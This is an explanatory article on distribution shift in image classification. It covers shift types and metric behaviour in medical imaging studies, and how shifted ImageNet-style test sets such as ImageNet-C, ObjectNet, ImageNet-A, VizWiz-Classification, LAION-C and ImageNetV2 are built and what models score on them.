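# Distribution shift in image and medical datasets: how it is constructed and which shifts models fail on

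## What is a distribution shift, and how is its effect on a model measured?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later used on. Developers train an image classifier on pictures labeled, for example, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", then check it on an in-distribution test set, which consists of pictures held back from the same source. This check predicts later performance only to the extent that later pictures resemble the earlier ones. They often differ because hospitals have different scanners and treat different patients.

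Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and tested it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital. The network ranked a random pneumonia case above a random pneumonia-free one 75.0% of the time on held-out NIH images, but only 69.5% of the time on Mount Sinai images. Yet 40.1% of the X-rays it flagged at Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.5% at NIH. This is mainly because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Whether the shift between hospitals harmed the network's performance therefore depends on which measure is used.

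### Which part of the distribution moved

Write X for an image and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of image and label that a source can produce. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it, both always valid:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The top line describes a case where the image comes first and the probability of each label depends on it. The bottom line describes a case where the patient is already ill or healthy and the image results from that condition. A distribution shift is a difference in P(X, Y) between training and use, and the common types differ in which factor changes.

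Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic with older patients sends in different images, but any given image has the same chance of showing disease as before. Under prevalence shift (also "label shift"), P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. More people are ill, but the disease looks the same in images. Under annotation shift, P(Y|X) changes because the labelling rule or the labeller changed. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of health centres in one international project that use slightly different grading scales, or that have trainees label images instead of senior radiologists. They see no clear remedy except to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them.

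Which split is natural depends on whether the image causes the label or the disease causes the image. To tell which, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a brain tumour would change, so the image causes the label, and the shift to look for is covariate or annotation shift. A laboratory's biopsy result would not change. In that case the disease causes the image, and prevalence shift is the more likely problem.

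Under prevalence shift, P(X|Y) stays fixed but P(Y|X) usually changes. Suppose an ambiguous image means a 50% chance of disease in a hospital where 20% of patients are ill. The odds of disease before seeing the image are 1 to 4, so the image multiplies the odds by four. In a hospital where only 2% are ill, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same image raises them to 4 to 49, a chance of about 7.5%. A model that still outputs 50% is badly wrong, even though the images of ill and healthy people have not changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift with P(Y|X) held constant. This works only when the image determines the label with certainty, as the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out. Castro and colleagues' definition,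 which holds P(X|Y) constant, is safer.

Researchers also name shifts by their origin. A collection-pipeline shift comes from how people found, filtered, labelled, resized or stored the images. A site shift occurs between places that produce images, such as hospitals with different scanners, protocols and patients. A population shift is a change in who or what the images show, such as age, disease mix or country. Castro and colleagues add two more specific terms. In an acquisition shift, the same anatomy yields a different image because the scanner or its settings changed. In a manifestation shift, the disease itself looks different in the body.

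Real distribution shifts usually combine several types. Mount Sinai's patients were 63.2 years old on average, and NIH's were 46.9. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were taken with portable machines because the patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department. The program that derived labels from Mount Sinai's written reports was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present when the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. Population, acquisition, annotation and prevalence therefore all differed between the two datasets, and Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate their effects.

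### New places and neglected groups

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treats all data as a mixture of domains. A domain might be one hospital, one camera or one region of the world, and its weight is its share of the mixture. This gives two different tests.

In domain generalization, the test domains do not appear in training. For example, a model is trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from another. The usual score is its average performance on the test data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but in different proportions, and the usual score is performance on the group where the model does worst. Some datasets combine the two shifts. In Koh and colleagues' satellite image dataset, the test images come from later years than the training images but cover the same regions. In their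 example, a model recognizes land use with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, a difference that an overall average would hide.

A developer can give more weight to a neglected group, because labelled examples of it are already in the training data, but can't do the same for a hospital that the training data never included.

### Performance measures, and why they disagree

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive images that the model flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative images that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged images that are truly positive, which is what a doctor wants to know when the model flags an image.

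AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without choosing a classification threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) defines the Brier score, for which lower is better, as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

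Now take a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, and 1,000 patients of whom 20% are ill. It flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and, wrongly, 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Of 260 alarms, 180 are right, and the positive predictive value is 0.69. Let prevalence fall to 2% and change nothing else. The model flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so 18 of 116 alarms are right, and the positive predictive value is 0.16. In general, with prevalence π:

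PPV = sensitivity · π / (sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π))

AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on how scores are distributed among ill patients and among healthy patients. Accuracy is 0.9 both times, but only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal here; *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists accuracy among the measures that vary with prevalence. A negative result is now more reliable, with 2 missed cases among 884 cleared patients instead of 20 among 740. The Brier score can improve even when the model is no better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. A model that gives every patient the local prevalence as their probability can't distinguish them at all, yet its score improves from 0.16 at 20% prevalence to about 0.02 at 2%.

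So the same shift can do serious harm to a clinic that must follow up every alarm without lowering AUROC. Metrics can also disagree because of the decision threshold. In *NeuroPlast*, a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its AUROC there was still 0.949 and its sensitivity 99.4%, but its specificity was 59.4%. The model still ranked most sick patients above most healthy ones, but with a threshold suited to Guangzhou, it misclassified about four in ten healthy people as ill.

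### What an accuracy gap can and cannot prove

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the in-distribution test set minus its accuracy on the shifted test set. The shifted set contains data for the same task that either come from a different source or were deliberately altered by researchers. The gap in AUROC is calculated the same way. The gap can be an inaccurate measure of the shift's effect for two reasons.

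Accuracy can also drop by chance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of this. With N cases in each test set and no shift, the probability that accuracy drops by more than Δ is at most exp(−NΔ²). Setting this bound to 5% gives Δ = √(ln 20 / N), which is 4.8 percentage points for 1,280 cases and about 17 points for 100. The paper counts a smaller drop as benign, which is generous because a harmful shift can go undetected in a small test set. Zech and colleagues' NIH network scored an AUROC of 0.725 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, which was not significantly lower than its 0.750 on NIH X-rays. But the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

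A model can also do worse after a shift because the new images are harder, which more data will not fix. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder for any model to pick out, including one trained there. Part of the performance gap would therefore remain even with no shift between training and test.

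To measure the effect of a shift, researchers can hold the test set fixed and change the training data. Ideally, they would train a comparison model entirely on the new source, but there is rarely enough labelled data. For four of their ten datasets, Koh and colleagues instead replace some of the original training examples with examples from the new source, keep the total about the same, and test both models on the remaining images from that source. On wheat, the mixed model scores 63.3% and the original 49.6%. The difference of 13.7 points is a fair estimate of how much the shift lowers the score. If anything, it is an underestimate, because the mixed model has to fit both sources at once. When there are many interchangeable domains, such as hundreds of wildlife cameras divided at random between training and test, it is enough to compare one model's scores on the original and new domains.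 Koh and colleagues also use this simpler comparison for the tissue slides of Camelyon17, where it is less clearly justified.

The pneumonia study contains the makings of the same check, since Zech and colleagues also trained a network on Mount Sinai's X-rays and another on both hospitals' together. These are the AUROCs:

| Test X-rays | Trained at the other hospital | Trained at the same hospital | Trained at both |
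|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.733 |

The NIH network's plain gap is 0.750 − 0.695 = 0.055. On the same Mount Sinai images, it scores 0.110 below the jointly trained network. The plain gap shows only half of this loss because the Mount Sinai images were easier. For the Mount Sinai network tested on NIH images, the plain gap is larger, 0.802 − 0.717 = 0.085, but the jointly trained network scores only 0.733 on those images. The shift therefore accounts for 0.016, which is small beside the uncertainty of about 0.03 either way in each figure. Most of the apparent loss came from a harder test set, whether because the disease was subtler there or because the labels were noisier.

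A weakness of this reading is that the joint network was trained on more X-rays overall, and more data tends to help. *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* avoids this problem by replacing training X-rays from one centre with X-rays from another, instead of adding them. Detection of lesions at the roots of teeth improved.

### Detectable, task-relevant, harmful

A shift is detectable if a statistical test can identify it, task-relevant if it changes the model's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a stated performance measure. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that targets harmful shifts. The user picks a risk, such as the error rate, and the alarm is meant to go off only when that risk has risen significantly.

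A shift can be detectable, task-relevant or harmful without being all three. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of women among chest X-rays. A test on the pneumonia classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of these shifts, while most tests on general image features detected substantially more, so the shift was detectable but barely task-relevant. The fall in prevalence from 20% to 2% is task-relevant because alarms drop from 260 to 116 per 1,000 patients, but it is harmless as measured by AUROC. Annotation shift can be harmful without being detectable or task-relevant. If only the labelling rule changes, the images and the model's outputs stay the same, so a shift detector that works without labels cannot detect the change, even though accuracy falls.

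### Underfitting and overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training images than on the in-distribution test set, which is how Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* defines the term. This happens because the model has learned chance patterns in the training sample. A model underfits when too little capacity, training or data keeps it from capturing more of the pattern in the training data. It then typically does poorly on both the training images and the in-distribution test set.

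A model can perform worse under distribution shift even when its training guards against overfitting. Zech and colleagues used the standard guard, stopping training as soon as performance on held-out images from the same source stopped improving, and their networks still did worse on images from other sources.

In theory, underfitting can make a model more sensitive to shift. Castro and colleagues note that if only the population changes, a correct estimate of P(Y|X) still holds for the new patients, provided the training data covered patients like them. A model that is too simple may not have learned a correct estimate. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line depends on where along the curve the data lie, so a line fitted to one part will be wrong for another. A model that had learned the curve would lose no accuracy. However, a weak model also has less accuracy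 to lose. One that guesses at random between two equally common classes scores about 50% on both test sets, giving an accuracy gap of about zero, so a small gap means little without the scores themselves.

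## How are shifted test sets of everyday photographs built?

Most shifted test sets of everyday photographs are variations on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs from the internet. Each photograph has one label from a list of 1,000, such as "table lamp" or "Persian cat". Another 50,000 validation images usually serve as the in-distribution test set. Developers have trained many public models on ImageNet, so anyone who builds a new test set with the same labels can immediately test those models on it.

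Builders differ in how much of the image they control. Some compute the change pixel by pixel, while others take photographs as they come and only add labels. Control makes it easier to say what caused a loss of accuracy, but the images tend to look less like those a model would meet in use. (ImageNetV2 is a special case, because its makers repeated ImageNet's own procedure and meant to change nothing.)

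### Computed corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The corruptions cover noise, blur (including that from a moving camera or a frosted window), weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million test images. Some corruptions also vary at random within a level, so no two images have the same fog pattern.

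Each damaged image keeps the object, framing and label of its undamaged original, so a loss of accuracy can't come from harder subjects, as it could with the North American wheat fields. It can come from lost information, because an image keeps its label even when thick fog may hide the object from a person too. The corruptions also overlap slightly, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "noise" image also has a little compression damage.

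Their main score is not an accuracy gap. For each corruption they add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network:

corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On clean images, its error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. Its lead over AlexNet therefore shrank under corruption, but how much depended on the type. The ratio was 57% for changed brightness, almost the same as on clean images, and 89% for frosted-glass blur.

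A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images. The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80%, model A's from 20% to 50% and model B's from 40% to 55%. Model A has the lower corruption error, 0.63 against 0.69. But A's error rose by 30 points and B's by only 15, so B has the lower relative corruption error, 0.41 against 0.82. Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet on this second score, even though the newer networks made far fewer errors overall.

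Hendrycks and Dietterich tell researchers not to train models on the 15 corruptions, since the test is meant to measure performance on corruptions that were not in the training data. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not help enough with other types.

Computed corruptions are also a poor substitute for other shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled images. Most worked well on computed corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

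### Staged photographs

Internet photographs tend to show objects in typical settings. If most pictures of wolves have snow in them, a model can learn to identify wolves by the snow. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, is called a shortcut. Andrei Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet, released in 2019, to break the link between such cues and the labels. *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021) explains that they collected new images instead of using ones already online. Crowdworkers took the photographs, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that the builders controlled the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

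In ObjectNet, the photographer knows what the object is before taking the picture, so nobody has to guess the label from the image afterwards. This method limits the choice of objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes them as indoor objects that many people own and can move, and that are not too large, too small, fragile or dangerous. The full set has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 kinds (18,574 images) match ImageNet classes. The licence forbids fine-tuning models on the images, so that ObjectNet remains a test set.

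When ObjectNet was released, leading ImageNet models did about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet. ObjectNet's builders deliberately included unusual angles and backgrounds, but *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out another difference that could contribute to the drop. ImageNet pictures often show a single isolated object, while ObjectNet pictures show rooms with several things in them. If the labelled object is a teapot, a model that correctly names the table under it gets no credit. To remove this factor, the paper adds a box around each target object and gives the models only what is inside it.

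The objection seems right to me about attribution, because staging controlled three factors, but clutter, lighting and the contents of people's homes changed along with them.

ObjectNet images that differ only in viewpoint would give better evidence about viewpoint than the overall loss does.

### Drawings, sculptures and other renditions

ImageNet-R keeps ImageNet's class names but changes the medium, with 30,000 images of 200 classes in forms such as cartoons, paintings, graffiti and sculptures. ImageNet-Sketch does the same with black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes. Yu and colleagues count 50,889 images in it.

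Here the builders choose the images but don't control what is in them. An artist who draws a dog may also change its pose, exaggerate its ears and leave out the background. A sketch removes colour, texture and surroundings at once, so a loss of accuracy on sketches is equally consistent with a model relying on texture, colour or background.

The labels also depend on a convention. ImageNet-R labels a sculpture of a dog as "dog", though a person could reasonably call it a statue. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore be annotation shift, if the model learned a stricter rule from the photographs in ImageNet.

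### Photographs that a model got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of ordinary, unaltered photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected in *Natural Adversarial Examples* because a model failed on them. They chose 200 ImageNet classes different enough that confusing any two would be a clear mistake, like labeling a Persian cat a candle, rather than an understandable one, like mixing up two breeds of terrier. They then downloaded user-tagged photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.

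The researchers filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks. They removed a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorized the class list then picked clear photographs showing only one of the classes. Of 81,413 downloaded photographs of dragonflies, 8,925 remained after the filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions and 80 after the students' selection. The finished set has 7,500 images.

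Ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their graduate students' accuracy at roughly 90%, so people can still recognize most of the photographs.

These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail on photographs in general, because the filter removed most of the easy ones. They also make the model used for filtering look worse than other models of equal accuracy. Suppose models A, B and C each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a builder keeps only the 100 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on this filtered set. If B has the same architecture and shares 80 of A's errors, it scores 20%. If C works differently and shares only 40, it scores 60%. All three are equally accurate on the original 1,000, so their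 scores on the filtered set differ only because of how many errors they share with A.

The same effect may influence ImageNet-A scores. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%, while DeiT-small, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), scored 19.0%. They interpret such differences as a sign that better architectures improve robustness. But some of the transformer's lead could come from being less closely related to the model used to filter the images, and the ImageNet-A score alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

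Selection bias can't fully explain the low scores on ImageNet-A. AlexNet is very different from ResNet-50 and classifies more than half of ImageNet's validation images correctly, yet it scored only 1.77% on ImageNet-A. If its errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would have scored far higher, so many of the photographs are evidently hard for several kinds of network. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest some reasons, such as networks associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

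### Splits within one dataset

Researchers can also create a shift without collecting new images. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones and divided the original classes between training and test. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. Only the kinds of animal or object within each broad label change, while the labels themselves and the way the photographs were collected stay the same.

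ImageNet's classes are already grouped in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but WordNet puts some things that look different in the same group, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand to group classes by appearance, then made four tasks from it, each with 13 to 30 broad classes. They randomly split each broad class's subclasses in half between training and test, so that neither half should be systematically harder.

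Human annotators were also tested on unseen subclasses. They saw training images from two unnamed groups and sorted new images into one or the other. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new images came from unseen subclasses, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. The models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Retraining a model's last layer on the new subclasses recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

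The comparison with people is loose because annotators chose between two groups, while models chose among at least 13. Annotators could also draw on what they already knew about Dalmatians, even with the name "dog" hidden. The main strength of the design is that differences in how the images were collected are unlikely to explain the result for models. However, the design requires training a model from scratch on the chosen half, since a model already trained on all of ImageNet has seen the test subclasses.

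Santurkar and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, but it is closer to what Koh and colleagues call domain generalization, because the test subclasses do not appear in the training data.

MetaShift, which Weixin Liang and James Zou released in 2022, groups photographs of the same kind of object by the object's surroundings. It uses detailed scene annotations from the Visual Genome image collection to form 12,868 groups, such as cats with cars and cats in bathrooms, across 410 classes. A researcher can train a model on cats in some contexts and test it on cats in others, and a distance score indicates how much two groups differ.

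Changing the context while keeping the class the same also changes other features of the photographs. Cats near cars, for example, are mostly outdoors, in different light and perhaps farther from the camera. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the change of setting caused errors, but not which part of the setting was responsible. The groups are also only as reliable as the original annotations. If nobody recorded that a photograph shows a bathroom, it can't be grouped under that context.

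### Photographs taken by blind people

To build VizWiz-Classification, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*) started with 39,189 photographs that blind people had taken with their phones and sent to remote helpers to find out what was in them. The researchers controlled neither the scene nor the camera, and many of the photographs are blurred, rotated or badly framed.

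Each photograph already had five captions. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari searched the captions for ImageNet class names, leaving out ambiguous names such as "boxer", which could mean a dog or an athlete. They kept photographs in which at least two captions mentioned a remaining class. Three crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test then marked every listed object they could see in each photograph, and a label was kept if at least two of them marked it. The final set has 8,900 photographs in 200 classes. More than a third have several labels, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them, which removes much of the problem that clutter causes in ObjectNet.

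Across 100 models, accuracy was between 15.7 and 42.3 percentage points lower on the VizWiz photographs than on ImageNet. Poor image quality explains only part of this drop. VOLO, the most accurate model on the new set, scored 87.0% on ImageNet, 59.7% on the VizWiz photographs without quality flaws and 51.8% on those with flaws, so its accuracy fell 27.3 points even without blur or bad framing. Other possible causes include different objects, different homes and a different mix of classes. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested the effect of the class mix by splitting the classes into rare, common and frequent ones, and found the same trend in each group.

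Their set can also be used to check whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to real flawed photographs. Across 90 models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet-C corresponded to only 0.56 points on the real photographs, and to 0.42 points for blur alone. Training methods meant to make models more robust gave no advantage on VizWiz beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicted. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that these methods are too closely tailored to computer-generated corruptions. ImageNet-C also lacks some common real flaws. None of its 15 corruptions is a rotation, for instance, yet models scored 14.6 points lower on rotated photographs than on clean ones, compared with 6 points lower on blurred ones.

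### Generated images with a severity dial

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine realistic changes with graded severity by using Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. ImageNet-C grades severity, but its damage to the images is artificial, and most collections of real photographs don't grade the changes they contain.

They first adjusted the generator's text input for each class so that its pictures looked more like ImageNet's. Then, for every combination of class and shift, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that pushes the generator towards, say, a dog in heavy snow. If θ stands for the generator's original weights and s for the strength of the shift, the generator uses

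θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

At s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and more snow appears as s rises. The adapter works only during the last 75% of the generation steps, after the rough layout has formed, so the same dog stays in roughly the same place. The published set covers 100 classes and 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather. It has 192,168 images, divided equally among an unshifted version and five severity levels.

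This makes it possible to find a failure point, the lowest strength at which a model misclassifies a given picture. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but with the cartoon style many came abruptly at around s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that a classifier may switch to "comic book", an ImageNet class, in which case the error arguably comes as much from the label as from the classifier. Some models also changed rank as the strength increased, which a single average would hide.

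A generator can ruin the object while changing the scenery, so the labels need checking. Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. On hand-labelled images, the filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of those that did. An earlier filter based on CLIP alone caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. Many of these wrongly removed images were just hard to classify, so removing them made the models' loss of accuracy look smaller. In a user study of the final set, about 1% of the images did not show their class.

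The filter may introduce a milder bias in the opposite direction from ImageNet-A's, because it keeps images that CLIP and DINOv2 can still recognize. This could favor networks related to those two. Generated images also differ from real photographs before any shift is applied, and a ResNet-50 classified only 74% of the unshifted ones correctly. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge this difference and the possibility that the generator changes more than the intended attribute. Measuring each model's drop in accuracy from s = 0 only partly corrects for the difference between generated and real images.

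At release, the best classifiers had a relative corruption error of 0.574, meaning that corruption reduced their accuracy by a little over half as much as it reduced AlexNet's.

### Test sets for models trained on the web

Whether a test set is shifted depends on the training data. Foggy or pixelated photographs were reasonably new to a network trained only on ImageNet. Many newer models learn from collections such as LAION, which contains hundreds of millions or even billions of lightly filtered web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the corruption types in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images. They also cite work showing that test sets based on style overlap with LAION. A web-trained model may therefore do well on sketches because it saw many of them in training.

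The model's accuracy is still useful to anyone with blurry photographs, but it is no longer good evidence that the model would work on kinds of images absent from its training data. Li and colleagues found that average accuracy across the models they compared stayed close to or above 60% on ImageNet-C, and they describe recent scores on ImageNet-era test sets as saturating.

The older test sets still work for networks trained only on ImageNet. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used ImageNet-C and BREEDS to test a method for estimating such networks' accuracy without labels. However, the method also uses CLIP, which was trained on web images, as a second model alongside the network being evaluated.

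LAION-C uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from other images. The other four break it into bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, scatter geometric shapes over it, or overlay a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 broad classes, which gives just over 130,000 images. They removed photographs that contained objects from more than one of the classes.

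LAION-C offers decent but incomplete evidence that its distortions are new to web-trained models. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, it is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with 40. Models also do worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence because its strongest distortion level was set so that either people or a particular model could only guess. The lower scores may therefore reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

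A large vision transformer scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs of the 16 classes and 57.3% on LAION-C, a gap of 42.5 points. To check that the distorted images were still solvable, the researchers fine-tuned the model on other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered in patches.

The results below date from each test set's release, except those for ObjectNet, which come from later accounts of it. They use different measures and numbers of classes, so they can't be used to rank the sets by difficulty.

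| Test set | Size | What changes | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 photographs, 75 versions each; 1,000 classes | Computed damage | ResNet-50: 76.7% of AlexNet's errors |
| ObjectNet | 50,000; 313 classes, 113 shared with ImageNet | Viewpoint, rotation, background | About 40–45% drop |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000; 200 classes | Medium | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889; 1,000 classes | Medium | – |
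| ImageNet-A | 7,500; 200 classes | Selection by ResNet-50's errors | DenseNet-121: about 2% accuracy |
| BREEDS | Four tasks; 13 to 30 classes | Subclasses | Drop of more than 30% in most cases |
| MetaShift | 12,868 groups; 410 classes | Context | – |
| VizWiz-Classification | 8,900; 200 classes | Photographer, scene, image quality | Drop of 15.7 to 42.3 points |
| CNS-Bench | 192,168; 100 classes | Generated style or weather | Best relative corruption error: 0.574 |
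| LAION-C | Over 130,000; 16 classes | Rare computed distortions | Best model: 67.5% accuracy |

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, showing them each image for 2.5 seconds. The best participant scored 55.2% and the average was 47.0%, both below the best model's 67.5%. The models' advantage was largest where shapes, patches or the checkerboard obscured the picture. At the strongest level, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models get the answer from what remains of the background.

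## Why do models score lower on a test set rebuilt by the same procedure?

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They collected 10,000 new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Every existing model they tested scored lower on the new set, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. If they had copied the procedure exactly, each model should have scored about the same on both sets.

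### Rebuilding the validation set

ImageNet's validation photographs came almost entirely from Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched there too, using each synonym of a class name as a query. They started with photographs from the year after July 2012, when ImageNet's makers published their final version, because a search of the original dates might have found only photographs that ImageNet's makers had left out. They also sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models already recognize.

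Many search results have little to do with the query, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted them. They saw grids of 48 pictures with the definition of one class and ticked every picture that belonged to the class. At least ten workers saw each grid. A picture's selection frequency is the share of these workers who ticked it. Recht and colleagues hid a few original validation images in every grid so that they could estimate selection frequencies for ImageNet as well.

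They then matched the new set to the old one, class by class. If half of a class's original images had selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1, then five of its ten new images came from that range. This set, MatchedFrequency, is what people usually mean by ImageNetV2. They built two easier sets from the same candidates. Threshold0.7 has ten images per class that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and TopImages has each class's ten images with the highest selection frequency. They checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels.

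| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The three new test sets all contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet average model accuracy varies by about 14 points between them. That is roughly the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet that Recht and colleagues tested.

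The ranking of the models hardly changed. PNASNet, the best model on the original images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2% accuracy and from first place to third. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0% and stayed 21st, while AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. The drop is large by the standards of the field. When a prediction counts as correct if the label is among a model's top five guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% of the best entry in ImageNet's 2013 competition.

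The same team had already rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Those pictures came from a larger collection in which each one is filed under a search keyword, so the team could closely match the original keyword proportions. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that stealth bombers make up 0.94% of the new set and 0.92% of the original. One researcher picked candidates and another rejected the unclear ones, leaving 2,000 images, known as CIFAR-10.1. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and again the models' ranking barely changed. The best model lost the least, falling from 98.4% to 95.5%.

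### Overfitting to a reused test set

Researchers had compared models on the same validation images for years and kept whatever scored best. Some of the apparent progress could therefore be a good fit to those particular images. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = overfitting to the old test images + difference between the old and new distributions + sampling error

Sampling error is too small to explain much of the drop. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval extends at most two.

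Overfitting is harder to measure because a single model's drop doesn't show how much comes from overfitting and how much from a shift, but comparing many models helps. Newer models' accuracy fell slightly less than older models' did, whereas overfitting should have made it fall further, since newer models have been through more rounds of tuning on the same images. AlexNet, from the early years of the competition, lost 12.5 percentage points, while the newer PNASNet lost 10.7. Across all models, each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new one.

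Recht and colleagues point out that test set reuse could still explain the lower scores. If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, newer models would not fall further than older ones and the ranking would stay the same.

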